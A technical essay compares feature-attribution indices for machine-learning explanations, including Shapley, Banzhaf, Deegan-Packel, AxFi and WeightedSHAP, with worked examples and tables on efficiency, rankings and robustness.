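After the division, both scores are probabilities. Suppose we pick a minimal sufficient set uniformly at random. A feature's Holler-Packel score is the probability that the set contains it, so these scores sum to the mean size of the minimal sufficient sets. If we then pick one member of the set uniformly at random, the probability that we pick a given feature is its Deegan-Packel score, so these scores sum to 1. For the accepted loan applicant, the Holler-Packel scores become 1/3 each and sum to 4/3. The Deegan-Packel scores become 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3.

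By the theorem, dividing by the number of sets must break minimal monotonicity. This matters when the indices are used to compare models, as Biradar and colleagues suggest. Their example replaces the second lender's rules with simpler ones. The same applicant is still unsuccessful, but the only minimal sufficient sets are now {age, credit} and {age, bank}. Age belongs to the same two sets as before, so its undivided Deegan-Packel score stays at 1, but its divided score rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A developer who compared the divided scores might conclude that age had become more important, although the only change was the loss of a set that didn't include age.

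Létoffé and colleagues can still claim minimal monotonicity for the divided scores because they define it differently. Their version compares two features in one problem. If every minimal sufficient set containing i also contains j, then i must not score higher than j. Dividing all the scores in a problem by the same number doesn't change their order, so the property still holds.

The Shapley value is an aggregator, although Biradar and colleagues rule it out because its formula uses sets other than the minimal ones. A set is sufficient exactly when it contains a minimal sufficient set, so the minimal sets determine the whole 0/1 function and hence its Shapley scores. Since the Shapley value has total 1 and satisfies symmetry and null feature, the impossibility theorem in the same paper implies that it fails minimal monotonicity. For example, feature 2 scores 1/2 in the classifier x1 AND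 x2 but only 1/4 in the four-feature classifier, although {1,2} is the only minimal sufficient set containing it in both. The drop is reasonable because {1,3,4} also guarantees the prediction in the four-feature classifier, so feature 2 is critical less often. Minimal monotonicity makes scores comparable, but it has the substantial drawback that they cannot reflect such alternatives.

### Totals for the four-feature classifier

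Létoffé and colleagues also adapt two voting indices that use all the sufficient sets, not just the minimal ones. Both credit only critical features. The Johnston score divides one unit equally among the critical features of each sufficient set that has any. For each sufficient set S, the Andjiga score gives every critical feature of S a credit of 1/|S|, however many there are. It then divides each feature's sum by the number of sufficient sets.

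They also define their own coverage score for a feature, which is the proportion of all inputs that agree with the instance on at least one minimal sufficient set containing that feature.

| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Features 3 and 4, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deegan-Packel, divided | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Holler-Packel, divided | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
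| Johnston | 17/6 | 3/2 | 1/3 | 5 |
| Andjiga | 7/20 | 7/30 | 1/15 | 43/60 |
| Coverage | 5/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 13/16 |

The Johnston total is the number of sufficient sets with at least one critical feature. Here all five sets have one, so the total is 5. The Responsibility row follows the formula. Létoffé and colleagues print values half as large, apparently because they divided by the number of minimal sufficient sets, although their definition does not include that step. Both versions give the same ranking.

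Every score in the table ranks feature 1 first, though it ties with feature 2 under Responsibility. The totals range from below 1 up to 5, so a reader can't meaningfully compare the sizes of two different scores for the same feature without knowing their totals.

### What the gamma-efficiency column records

Létoffé and colleagues compare their scores on nine properties, including gamma-efficiency. Because almost any score is gamma-efficient for some γ, they also record whether γ is certain to differ from zero and how hard γ is to compute. They grade the difficulty as easy, medium or hard, or give the value of γ where it is constant.

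| Score | γ certain to be non-zero? | Difficulty or value of γ | Total in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | no | easy | 11/16 |
| SHAP with a similarity function | yes | easy | 11/16 |
| Shapley, 0/1 function | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf, 0/1 function | yes | medium | 5/4 |
| Deegan-Packel, divided | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Holler-Packel, divided | yes | medium | 5/2 |
| Responsibility | yes | hard | 5/3 |
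| Andjiga | yes | 1 | 43/60 |
| Coverage | yes | hard | 13/16 |

SHAP fails because its scores can sum to zero, as in the earlier one-feature classifier that outputs 0, 1 or 2. The sum is never zero for a non-constant classifier with two classes and uniform inputs, because the average output lies strictly between the two labels.

The similarity function avoids the problem by replacing the model's output with 1 for inputs that have the same prediction as the instance and 0 for all others. The worth of a set is the probability that the prediction stays the same when we fix the features in the set. The full set has worth 1, and the empty set has a lower worth because the classifier is not constant, so the total is always positive. In the one-feature example, it is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The total also doesn't depend on which numbers represent the classes.

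Scores built from sufficient sets are never negative, and every feature in a minimal sufficient set scores more than zero, so the sum must be positive. The "yes" for these scores follows from this, and the only thing the column adds is how hard it is to find γ.

The entry for Andjiga is wrong. Létoffé and colleagues' own scores for this classifier are 7/20, 7/30, 1/15 and 1/15, which sum to 43/60. This total is the proportion of critical features in a sufficient set, averaged over all sufficient sets. The proportion is 1 for {1,2} and {1,3,4}, 2/3 for {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}, and 1/4 for the full set. The total reaches 1 only if every member of every sufficient set is critical, which requires the full set to be the only sufficient set.

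The value 1 would be correct for a score that gave 1/|S| to every member of a sufficient set S, critical or not. But under that rule, a feature that has no effect on the classifier's output would have a positive score, because it belongs to the full set of features, which is sufficient. Létoffé and colleagues also list Andjiga as giving zero to every such feature, so they must have intended the rule that counts only critical features.

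### A known total can accompany a poor ranking

Létoffé and colleagues give an example with seven features and the minimal sufficient sets {1}, {2,3,4,5,6} and {2,3,4,5,7}. Feature 1 alone guarantees the prediction, but it belongs to only one set, so its Holler-Packel score, divided by the number of sets, is 1/3, the same as the scores of features 6 and 7. Features 2 to 5 score 2/3 each. The total is 11/3, the mean size of the three sets, as the theory requires, so checking the total would not reveal the problem with feature 1's score.

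This happens because Holler-Packel counts the two large sets as separate reasons for the prediction, even though they differ only in their last member. The Shapley value on the 0/1 function is much less sensitive to this overlap. It gives feature 1 a score of 17/21, or about 0.81, and each of features 2 to 5 a score of 3/70, or about 0.04.

Deegan-Packel also ranks feature 1 first in this example, and Létoffé and colleagues write that clear failures of that index are harder to find. But their example becomes one if six interchangeable features, instead of two, can complete the large set. Features 2 to 5 then belong to six sets of size 5, so their undivided scores are 6/5 each, while feature 1 still scores 1. Dividing by the number of sets, seven, makes the total exactly 1 but still ranks features 2 to 5 above feature 1. The Shapley score of feature 1 stays above 4/5 however many alternatives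 we add, because features 2 to 5 must all arrive before feature 1 for it to be redundant.

Responsibility has the opposite weakness, since it depends on the size of one set and not on how many sets there are. In another of their examples, feature 2 belongs to ten sets of size 3, each combining it with a different pair from five other features. Features 1 and 8 form a single set of size 2. Responsibility gives features 1 and 8 a score of 1/2 each and feature 2 a score of 1/3. The Banzhaf value reverses the order, with 39/64 for feature 2 and 19/64 for feature 1.

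*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) cites such results as a reason to keep the Shapley value and change the characteristic function that SHAP uses. The examples support this position to the extent that the failures come from counting sets in a list, which the Shapley and Banzhaf values avoid. But the examples do not show that the Shapley ranking is better because its scores total 1, since the Banzhaf value ranks these features sensibly without that total.

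### Sets that can change the prediction

Another starting point is the contrastive set, a set of features that can alter the prediction if they change while all the others keep their values. A contrastive set is minimal if no smaller set within it is also contrastive. In the four-feature classifier, the minimal contrastive sets are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}. They carry the same information as the minimal sufficient sets, because a set is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every minimal contrastive set.

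The scores can still change when we apply the same formula to the other list. The divided Holler-Packel scores become 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so feature 2 overtakes feature 1, and the total falls from 5/2 to 5/3. The divided Deegan-Packel scores become 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Their total is 1 for both lists, but features 1 and 2 now tie.

Létoffé and colleagues prove that the Shapley and Banzhaf scores do not depend on the choice of list. Adding a feature to a set makes it sufficient exactly when adding that feature to the set of all the remaining features makes that set contrastive. If the first set starts with s of the n features, the second starts with n − s − 1, and both scores give these two sizes the same weight.

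### AxFi and the counting of adversarial examples

The Shapley-like and Banzhaf-like scores of Huang and colleagues rest on contrastive sets. Their name is AxFi, short for adversarial examples-based feature importance. Each group of inputs in the characteristic function described earlier belongs to one minimal contrastive set Y. It consists of adversarial examples, which here are inputs that have a different prediction and differ from the instance in exactly the features of Y. Write w(Y) for the number of adversarial examples in the group of Y, and m for the number of groups. The worth of a set S is

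v(S) = (1/m) × Σ w(Y),

where the sum runs over the minimal contrastive sets Y that share a feature with S.

The worked example has three features. The first and third can be 0, 1 or 2, and the second can be 0 or 1. The instance is (2,1,2), and 11 of the 18 possible inputs have a different prediction from it. Changing one feature never alters the prediction, but changing any pair can: {1,2} in one way, {1,3} in four and {2,3} in two. The other four of the 11 inputs change all three features, so they do not count.

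Any two features are sufficient here, so every symmetric score on the 0/1 function gives all three features the same value. AxFi gives them different values because fixing feature 3 rules out six adversarial examples, fixing feature 1 rules out five, and fixing feature 2 rules out three. The Banzhaf-like scores equal the Shapley-like scores given earlier (5/6, 1/2 and 1), so both totals are 7/3.

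The agreement occurs because the groups are small. A feature in Y adds w(Y)/m to a set if no other member of Y is there yet, and otherwise adds nothing for that group. If features arrive in random order, the feature comes before all the other members of Y with probability 1/|Y|. In a random set where each feature is present half the time, all the others are absent with probability (1/2)^(|Y| − 1). These probabilities are equal when Y has one or two members. With three members they are 1/3 and 1/4, and the ratio between them grows as Y gets larger.

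| Members of Y | Total for the group, Shapley-like | Total for the group, Banzhaf-like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w(Y)/m | w(Y)/m |
| 2 | w(Y)/m | w(Y)/m |
| 3 | w(Y)/m | 3/4 of w(Y)/m |
| 4 | w(Y)/m | 1/2 of w(Y)/m |
| 5 | w(Y)/m | 5/16 of w(Y)/m |

The loan example has larger groups. To turn the accepted applicant into a rejected one, we would have to change her credit score, her bank balance, and either her age or the loan's purpose, so there are two minimal contrastive sets, each with three members. If we count each group as one input, the Shapley-like scores are 1/6 for age and for purpose and 1/3 for credit score and for bank balance, which sum to 1. The Banzhaf-like scores are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to 3/4. All the scores shrink by the same factor here, but when groups differ in size, the scores of members of larger groups shrink more.

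Huang and colleagues prove that counting every group as one turns the Shapley-like score into the divided Deegan-Packel score on contrastive sets. AxFi is therefore a weighted Deegan-Packel score, and its total differs from 1 because of the weights. If every feature is 0 or 1, each group has exactly one member, and the two scores are equal.

The total also depends on how one measures a group. Huang and colleagues define the weight as a number of inputs, but their software uses the proportion of adversarial inputs among those obtainable by varying the features in Y. In the three-feature example, the proportions are 1/6, 4/9 and 1/3. Using them lowers the total from 7/3 to 17/54, although feature 3 still ranks first and feature 2 last.

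### Which properties AxFi satisfies

Huang and colleagues prove that both versions satisfy symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom, and that the Shapley-like version is also efficient. Both give a positive score to every feature in some minimal sufficient set and zero to every other feature. Both are also monotonic for contrastive sets, meaning that if every minimal contrastive set containing feature i also contains feature j, then i does not score higher than j. Huang and colleagues also list gamma-efficiency among the properties.

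The corresponding property for sufficient sets does not hold. In the counterexample, the minimal contrastive sets are {1}, with one adversarial example, and {2,3}, with five. The minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {1,3}, so no set without feature 1 can guarantee the prediction. Yet feature 1 scores 1/2, while features 2 and 3 score 5/4 each. The scores total 3, the average number of adversarial examples per minimal contrastive set.

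Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. It suits the aim of excluding as many adversarial examples as possible, since fixing feature 2 excludes five times as many as fixing feature 1. But the number of examples depends on how finely the data record each feature. If a lender's form offered twenty purposes for a loan instead of two, the group containing purpose could grow many times over, and so could its members' scores, even if the rule for accepting applicants stayed the same. The proportions used in the software reduce this effect but do not remove it, because they depend on which values the form allows.

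AxFi is clearly easier to compute for some models. The decision tree with 30 features that has 1,024 minimal sufficient sets has only 20 minimal contrastive sets. Huang and colleagues prove that AxFi scores can be computed in polynomial time for any decision tree, whereas Responsibility requires finding the smallest sufficient set, which is NP-hard for trees. For other kinds of model, the number of minimal contrastive sets can also grow exponentially.

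## What do experiments show about scores that give up efficiency?

An experiment isolates the effect of giving up efficiency only if it compares scores that use the same characteristic function. If the function changes too, a difference in the results may be unrelated to what the scores sum to. Semivalues allow a comparison with the function held fixed, because they differ only in how they weight sets of different sizes.

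### Shapley and Banzhaf weights on the same function

Neel Patel, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick used the Banzhaf index to explain models in 2021, and Karczmarz and colleagues applied the Banzhaf value to tree models in 2022. Huang and colleagues compared the Banzhaf value directly with the Shapley value in their AxFi experiments. Both versions of AxFi use the same function, which counts the adversarial examples that a set of features rules out. The experiments covered ten tabular datasets, with 50 test instances from each, and the models were decision trees, boosted trees or logistic regression.

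Huang and colleagues compared rankings using rank-biased overlap. They gave agreement on the top feature a weight of 1/2, agreement on the top two a weight of 1/4, and so on down to the top five, so two identical rankings score 31/32, or 0.97. The table gives the mean overlap of the Shapley-like AxFi ranking with three others.

| Dataset | Banzhaf-like AxFi | Deegan-Packel, divided | SHAP, absolute values |
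|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| COMPAS | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Recidivism | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Auto-MPG | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Boston House Prices | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Vehicle | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Wine-Recognition | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Openstack | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Qt | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

Dropping efficiency left the top five features almost unchanged on most of the datasets. Changing what the scores measure, as in the last two columns, had a far larger effect.

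Some of the agreement follows from how AxFi is defined, because its two versions give equal scores whenever every minimal contrastive set has at most two members. The exception is Vehicle, where the overlap for one instance was only 0.09. Vehicle had many minimal sets, and if many of them were also large, that would explain the low overlap. The result may therefore not hold for models in which many features interact.

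### Attacks that mislead SHAP and LIME

Biradar and colleagues tested their three scores on classifiers designed to hide a bias from SHAP and from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs near an instance. For almost every test instance, the classifier's decision depended on race (in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants) or gender (in the German Credit data). The table shows how often each method ranked that feature first.

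| Data and target of the attack | Method under attack | Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 0% | 84.5% | 92.1% |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 41.6% | 86.7% | 94.6% |
| German Credit, LIME | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit, SHAP | 0% | 87% | 93% |

Responsibility has the highest figures partly because it produces many ties. On COMPAS it also ranked each of two irrelevant features first in about 60 per cent of instances, compared with about 15 per cent for the other two indices.

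The scores that resisted the attacks do not satisfy efficiency, but that is probably not why they resisted. They use exact sufficient sets, whereas SHAP and LIME rely on the model's outputs at sampled points. Biradar and colleagues did not include the Shapley value on the 0/1 function, which would have been the natural comparison because it uses the same sufficient sets and has total 1.

### Learning the weights

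In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) kept SHAP's characteristic function and changed only the weights. They considered efficiency unnecessary for ranking features and looked for weights that would rank them better.

The experiments evaluate a ranking by revealing the features one at a time, from the largest score magnitude to the smallest, and adding up the distance between the expected output and the actual prediction after each step. A lower sum means that the top features recover the prediction sooner.

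One test case is the model 1.5x1 + x2, with standard normal features whose correlation is 0.6. At the instance (1, −2), the prediction is −0.5. The expected output is 2.1 given only x1 and −3.8 given only x2. The SHAP scores are 2.7 and −3.2, so SHAP ranks feature 2 first. But revealing only feature 1 leaves a smaller error (2.6) than revealing only feature 2 (3.3).

With two features, this test always favours the semivalue that scores each feature by its last contribution, meaning its contribution when everything else is already present. The error after revealing one feature is exactly the size of the other feature's last contribution, so ranking by last contributions always gives the lowest possible error. The test also leaves out the error before any feature is revealed, which here is only 0.5, so revealing either feature alone makes the estimate worse.

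Kwon and Zou also ran a simulation with 100 features, where every pair had a correlation of 0.6 and only 20 features affected the target. They fitted a linear model to 10,000 examples and explained 100 others. The table gives means and standard errors.

| Weights | Recovery error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Last contribution only | 1.49 ± 0.06 | 9.23 ± 0.02 |
| Shapley | 1.65 ± 0.08 | 6.16 ± 0.04 |
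| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 7.90 ± 0.11 |

WeightedSHAP tries about a dozen semivalues on each instance and keeps the one with the lowest recovery error. The list includes the Shapley value, so WeightedSHAP cannot do worse than Shapley on this measure. The first two rows are a fairer comparison because both use fixed weights, and the advantage over Shapley is much smaller there.

Most of the semivalues on the list come from beta distributions. In the notation of the 1981 theorem, the measure ξ has a density proportional to tᵇ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵃ⁻¹. Setting a = b = 1 gives the Shapley value. Increasing a puts more weight on small sets, and increasing b puts more on large ones. WeightedSHAP chooses the weights separately for each instance, so it is not itself a semivalue, and a feature's scores on two instances may come from different weights.

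Kwon and Zou then tested gradient-boosted models on four regression and eight classification datasets. They also measured how well the top-ranked features predict the true target, which WeightedSHAP does not optimize directly. On an aerofoil noise dataset, WeightedSHAP's top ten features gave a mean squared error of 0.53, and the Shapley ranking never reached an error that low. On credit-card fraud, WeightedSHAP's top 14 features gave an AUC of 0.995 (a measure of how well a model separates two classes, maximum 1), while the Shapley ranking's AUC was always lower.

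These results are better evidence, but they have two limits. First, Kwon and Zou tripled the number of features in each dataset by adding artificial ones correlated with the real ones, and their own two-feature cases show that Shapley rankings do worse when correlation is high. Second, every ranking ends with the full set of features, so the full aerofoil model apparently also has an error above 0.53. Features that predict the target better than the model does do not necessarily explain the model better.

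Kwon and Zou also reversed the test, adding the least important features first, and learned new weights for it. They acknowledge that no single attribution method does well on both versions and that researchers have not agreed on a measure of quality. Their experiments show that other weights can beat Shapley's at a specific task, but the best weights depend on the task.

### Why contributions to large sets are noisy

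In the simulation, the last contribution had the largest estimation error. A marginal contribution is the difference between two worths, both of which are estimates. Their errors don't necessarily shrink as the set grows, but the true difference between them often does, because the features already in the set carry much of the added feature's information.

Kwon and Zou's formula for linear models lets us calculate how much a feature's contribution shrinks when it joins a larger set of features. In their simulation, the largest coefficient is 1. When the feature with that coefficient joins the empty set, it typically changes the expected output by about 11, mainly because it is informative about the other 19 features that matter. When it joins the other 99 features, it typically changes the output by only about 0.6. An estimation error of 0.5 is minor in the first case but almost as large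 as the contribution in the second.

However, the large early contributions are a poor guide to importance. A feature with coefficient 0 also changes the expected output by about 11 when it joins the empty set, purely because it is correlated with the other features, but it contributes nothing when it joins last. In this simulation, contributions to large sets distinguish the features that the model uses from those it ignores, but estimates of them are the least reliable. Spreading the weight over several set sizes is a compromise between distinguishing these features and getting reliable estimates.

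### Scores for training examples

Semivalues are also used to value training data. Here the players are training examples, and the worth of a set is the performance of a model trained on it. Diehl and Wilson (2025) explain in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that many researchers in this field have reconsidered efficiency because a model's performance is not a concrete reward to divide, so they often use only the ranking of the examples.

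Kwon and Zou had already applied the beta-distribution weights to training examples in Beta Shapley, with promising results in detecting low-quality data. They report that contributions to small sets are more useful for that task because they expose mislabelled examples more effectively. Their feature simulation favoured large sets, so a weighting that works for examples may be wrong for features.

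Wang and Jia's *Data Banzhaf* (2022), subtitled *A Robust Data Valuation Framework for Machine Learning*, gives all sets equal weight. A short calculation shows one sense in which this is robust. Training twice on the same examples can give different accuracies, so suppose that each worth has an independent random error with variance σ². Each worth appears once in a player's score, so the variance of the score is

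2σ² × Σ p(S)²,

where the sum runs over the sets S without the player and p(S) is the weight on S. The weights sum to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Among semivalues, the Banzhaf value therefore has the least noise of this kind.

With ten players, the standard deviation of a score is 1.41σ for the last contribution alone, 0.22σ for the Shapley value and 0.06σ for the Banzhaf value. About 86 per cent of the Shapley variance comes from two of the 512 sets that a player can join: the empty set and the set of all the other players. Each of these has weight 1/10, so errors there are unlikely to average out.

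This is compatible with the earlier result that the Banzhaf value can magnify errors in v, because that result concerned the worst case, in which the errors all push the scores in the same direction. Independent errors mostly cancel.

Less noise does not always make a ranking more reliable, because the scores may shrink too. In the classifier that checks whether an odd number of ten features equal 1, each Shapley score is 0.05 and each Banzhaf score is about 0.001. If σ is 0.01, the Shapley scores are about 23 times their noise, and the Banzhaf scores are less than twice theirs. Work on Banzhaf valuation continues, for example in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026).

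### Can someone exploit the choice?

Even without noise, a ranking can depend on the choice of semivalue. In the earlier example, where feature 1 belongs to one minimal sufficient set of size 2 and feature 2 to ten of size 3, the Shapley and Banzhaf values both rank feature 2 above feature 1. Beta weights with a = 16 and b = 1 reverse the order because they favor small sets, which rarely contain the two other features that feature 2 needs. Among the binomial semivalues, the order switches at about t = 0.13.

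Someone who chooses the weights after seeing the results can therefore sometimes choose which feature ranks first. WeightedSHAP searches for the weights that best recover a prediction, but the same search could be used to find weights that make a sensitive feature appear least important. Requiring efficiency prevents this because only one semivalue is efficient, but it does not restrict the choice of characteristic function.

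Diehl and Wilson show that this second choice can also be abused. They keep the semivalue fixed and vary the worths in ways that leave the final model unchanged. For example, an analyst must decide how to score a model trained on very few examples. One software package for data valuation ignores sets of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the dataset or learning algorithm.

Suppose an untrained model has accuracy 0.5. Training it on example A alone gives 0.8, on B or C alone 0.6, on any two examples 0.8, and on all three 0.9. The analyst might decide that one example is too few to train on and assign each one-example training set a worth of 0.5.

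| Example | Shapley | Shapley, singles ignored | Banzhaf | Banzhaf, singles ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.175 |
| B and C, each | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| Total | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.525 |

If contributors are paid in proportion to their scores, A's share falls from a half to a third under either value. Efficiency keeps the Shapley total at 0.4, so B and C gain exactly what A loses, but it does not protect A's share. The last contributions are 0.1 for every example under both rules because they do not involve single examples.

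The weights determine how much such a decision matters. In one of Diehl and Wilson's cases, an analyst fits a linear regression with 100 input variables to 1,000 records, and the method has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records. The Shapley value puts 10 per cent of its weight on sets that small, and the Banzhaf value puts almost none on them. Beta weights with a = 16 and b = 1 put about 81 per cent on them, so the scores would depend mostly on how the analyst handled these small sets.

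Diehl and Wilson conclude that simple algorithms can search the defensible options for one that favours chosen contributors, and that an honest analyst has no principled way to pick among those options. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) independently reports the same sensitivity and proposes a way to measure it.

The method relies on linearity, which every semivalue satisfies. Suppose one training example scores 3 and 1 under two performance measures, and another scores 1 and 2. Under any weighted average of the measures, each example's score is the same weighted average of its two scores, so the first example ranks higher whenever the first measure has more than a third of the weight. An analyst can plot every example by its two scores to see how far the measure could change before the ranking does.

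### Keeping efficiency and giving up other axioms

Unlike WeightedSHAP, the method in *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) keeps SHAP's total, but it uses far fewer sets than SHAP. The method, called ESENSC_rev2 in the March 2026 version, averages each feature's contribution to the empty set and its contribution to the set of all other features. If these averages do not add up to v(N) − v(∅), it divides the difference equally among the features for which at least one of the two contributions is non-zero. With 16 features, it needs 34 worths, while exact SHAP needs 65,536.

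For the four-feature classifier with uniform inputs, the averages are 13/32, 3/32, 1/32 and 1/32. They fall short of the SHAP total of 11/16 by 1/8, so each feature receives another 1/32. The results are close to SHAP:

| Feature | ESENSC | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84/192 | 83/192 |
| 2 | 24/192 | 27/192 |
| 3 | 12/192 | 11/192 |
| 4 | 12/192 | 11/192 |

Hiraki and colleagues tested ESENSC on neural networks and boosted trees trained to predict house prices in California. They added random features to the eight real ones, and could compute exact SHAP for up to 16 features. ESENSC's scores were close to SHAP's in both size and order, and often closer than those from standard approximations of SHAP. Results were similar on a credit-risk dataset with 6 to 16 features.

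The agreement reflects the models as much as the method. Hiraki and colleagues prove that ESENSC equals SHAP when no more than two features interact at a time, and the Banzhaf value also equals SHAP in that case. The random features in the housing data had no real effect on prices, so adding them was unlikely to create strong interactions among many features.

ESENSC can differ sharply from the Shapley value when such interactions matter. On the 0/1 function of the four-feature classifier, ESENSC gives feature 1 the whole total of 1, because no single feature is sufficient and only feature 1 is critical to the full set. The other three features get zero, although each belongs to a minimal sufficient set. The Shapley value gives feature 1 only 7/12. Hiraki and colleagues use a four-player game to show that ESENSC can give a feature a negative score even when adding features never lowers the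 worth of a set.

They also tested proportional rules, which divide the total in proportion to the features' contributions to the empty set. These rules were unstable because positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which makes the scores very large. For example, if two features' contributions are 10 and −9 and the total is 15, their scores are 150 and −135. These scores satisfy efficiency exactly, but each is at least nine times the total in magnitude.

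## When should scores add up to the prediction, and can rescaling make them?

The unstable proportional rules show that scores can add up to the correct total without giving a useful explanation. Whether a useful explanation needs the correct total depends on how someone wants to use the scores.

### The case for efficiency

Il Idrissi and colleagues value efficiency because it ties the scores to the quantity being explained, and they use the axiom to construct attributions in three steps. They pick a quantity worth explaining, such as one prediction or the variance of the model's output, then a function v for which v(N) is that quantity, and finally an efficient rule that divides it among the features. The choice of v matters most, because no rule can correct a badly chosen function. They suggest that SHAP appeals mainly because it decomposes a prediction, and less because of the particular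 way the Shapley value averages contributions.

The recipe does not determine which rule to use. Besides the Weber set, Il Idrissi and colleagues describe the Harsanyi set, which uses the terms m_T u_T that make up a game. A rule in this set divides each amount m_T among the members of T, in any non-negative proportions that sum to 1. The Shapley value divides each amount equally.

On the 0/1 function of the four-feature classifier at (1,1,1,1), the amounts are 1 for {1,2}, 1 for {1,3,4} and −1 for the full set. Giving all of them to feature 1 produces the efficient scores 1, 0, 0 and 0. The Banzhaf value distributes all of an amount that belongs to two features, three quarters of one that belongs to three, and half of one that belongs to four. Its total is 1 + 3/4 − 1/2 = 5/4, which exceeds 1 because it leaves out half of the negative amount but only a quarter of the amount for {1,3,4}.

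The recipe also needs to specify a reference, because efficient scores sum to v(N) − v(∅) and so explain the prediction relative to v(∅). Sarpong and Commey list common choices of reference, including an input of all zeros, the average input and random draws from the training data. If we set absent features to 0 in the four-feature classifier, the output is 1 exactly when the present features form a sufficient set, and the Shapley scores sum to 1. If we average over the absent features instead, we get the SHAP scores, which sum to 11/16. Both sets of scores are efficient explanations of the same output, so we can't use efficiency to choose between the references.

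### Importance as the chance of being critical

Létoffé and colleagues measure importance by the chance of being critical. They argue that importance is more like voting power than a payoff in a general cooperative game, so there is no payout to share.

The features' probabilities of being critical need not sum to 1, because several features can be critical at once. Suppose we put each feature into a set with probability 1/2. A feature is critical if adding it to the set or removing it would change whether the set is sufficient. If the set is {1,2}, both members are critical, and if it is empty, no feature is. A feature's Banzhaf score is its probability of being critical, so the total of 5/4 is the average number of critical features.

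The voting analogy shows that a measure of importance doesn't need a fixed total, but it gives no reason to avoid one. If the features are added one at a time in random order, exactly one of them turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. A feature's Shapley score on the 0/1 function is its chance of being that one, so the scores sum to 1. Shapley and Shubik's index measures voting power in the same way, so its scores also sum to 1.

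It also applies more naturally to classification than to regression. If a model values a house at £300,000, there is no obvious winning coalition, and a seller may well want to know how many pounds each feature added.

### What the standard indices guarantee

*Dimensions of Power* compares four indices for single features. Leave-one-out is another name for the last contribution. The Owen value applies the Shapley value twice, first between predefined groups of features and then within each group.

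Two of the properties it checks are specific to explanation. Success requires at least one feature to have a non-zero score unless every set has worth zero. Counterfactuality requires the sign of a feature's score to match the sign of its last contribution. Some guarantees hold only when the game is monotonic (adding features never lowers a set's worth) or strictly monotonic (adding features always raises it).

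| Index | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Success | Counterfactuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | if strictly monotonic | yes |
| Shapley | yes | yes | yes | if monotonic | if strictly monotonic |
| Banzhaf | no | yes | yes | if monotonic | if strictly monotonic |
| Owen | yes | no | yes | if monotonic | if strictly monotonic |

The Shapley and Banzhaf rows differ only in the efficiency column, so someone who prefers the Banzhaf value needs a reason from outside the table, such as its lower noise when worths have independent errors.

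Leave-one-out is not efficient in general, but it satisfies counterfactuality in every game, which the Shapley and Banzhaf values do not always do. In the four-feature classifier, the other three features are still sufficient when feature 2 is removed, yet both values give feature 2 a positive score. *Dimensions of Power* suggests leave-one-out for direct decisions about individual features, and the Shapley or Banzhaf value for a broader picture of how features contribute.

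Scores can satisfy efficiency and still fail to show how features change the worth. In one of the paper's examples with three features, {1} and {2,3} have worth 1 and all other sets have worth 0. Every Shapley score is 0, because each feature's positive and negative contributions cancel. The scores sum to v(N), which is also 0, so checking the total would not detect this failure.

### Decomposing one prediction

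An unequal total is most misleading when a reader wants to divide one prediction among the features. Suppose we apply the Banzhaf weights to SHAP's characteristic function for the four-feature classifier, with all inputs equally likely. The scores are 57/128, 21/128, 9/128 and 9/128, which sum to 3/4. Adding them to the average output of 5/16 gives 17/16, although the classifier never outputs more than 1. Adding the SHAP scores to the same average gives 1, which is the prediction.

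Reporting γ beside the scores partly solves the problem. A reader who sees a total of 3/4 next to a difference of 11/16 knows that the scores overshoot by 1/16. We could also print −1/16 as a separate remainder, so that the average, the scores and the remainder add up to the prediction. But readers can't tell from γ alone that the remainder comes from interactions among three or more features and belongs to no single feature.

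A remainder is acceptable only if it is small. The earlier classifier checks whether an odd number of ten features equal 1, and the remainder for its Banzhaf scores would be 98 per cent of the difference to be explained.

*Dimensions of Power* also describes cardinality-based indices, which score set sizes instead of features. They list separately the steps in mean worth that add up to a semivalue's total, so they can help show where a mismatch comes from. For the 0/1 function of the four-feature classifier, going from two features to three adds 7/12 to the Shapley total but 7/8 to the Banzhaf total, and this step is the main source of the excess.

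### Ranking the features of one instance

Scores used only for ranking don't need to add up to the prediction. Multiplying them all by a positive constant leaves their order unchanged, so reporting γ adds nothing to the ranking either.

Two attribution methods can both give efficient scores and still rank features differently. *Dimensions of Power* gives an example in which a model predicts a disease from symptoms such as fever, cough and fatigue, and the Shapley and Owen values rank the symptoms differently. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Multiplying each method's scores by a positive constant could not raise that correlation.

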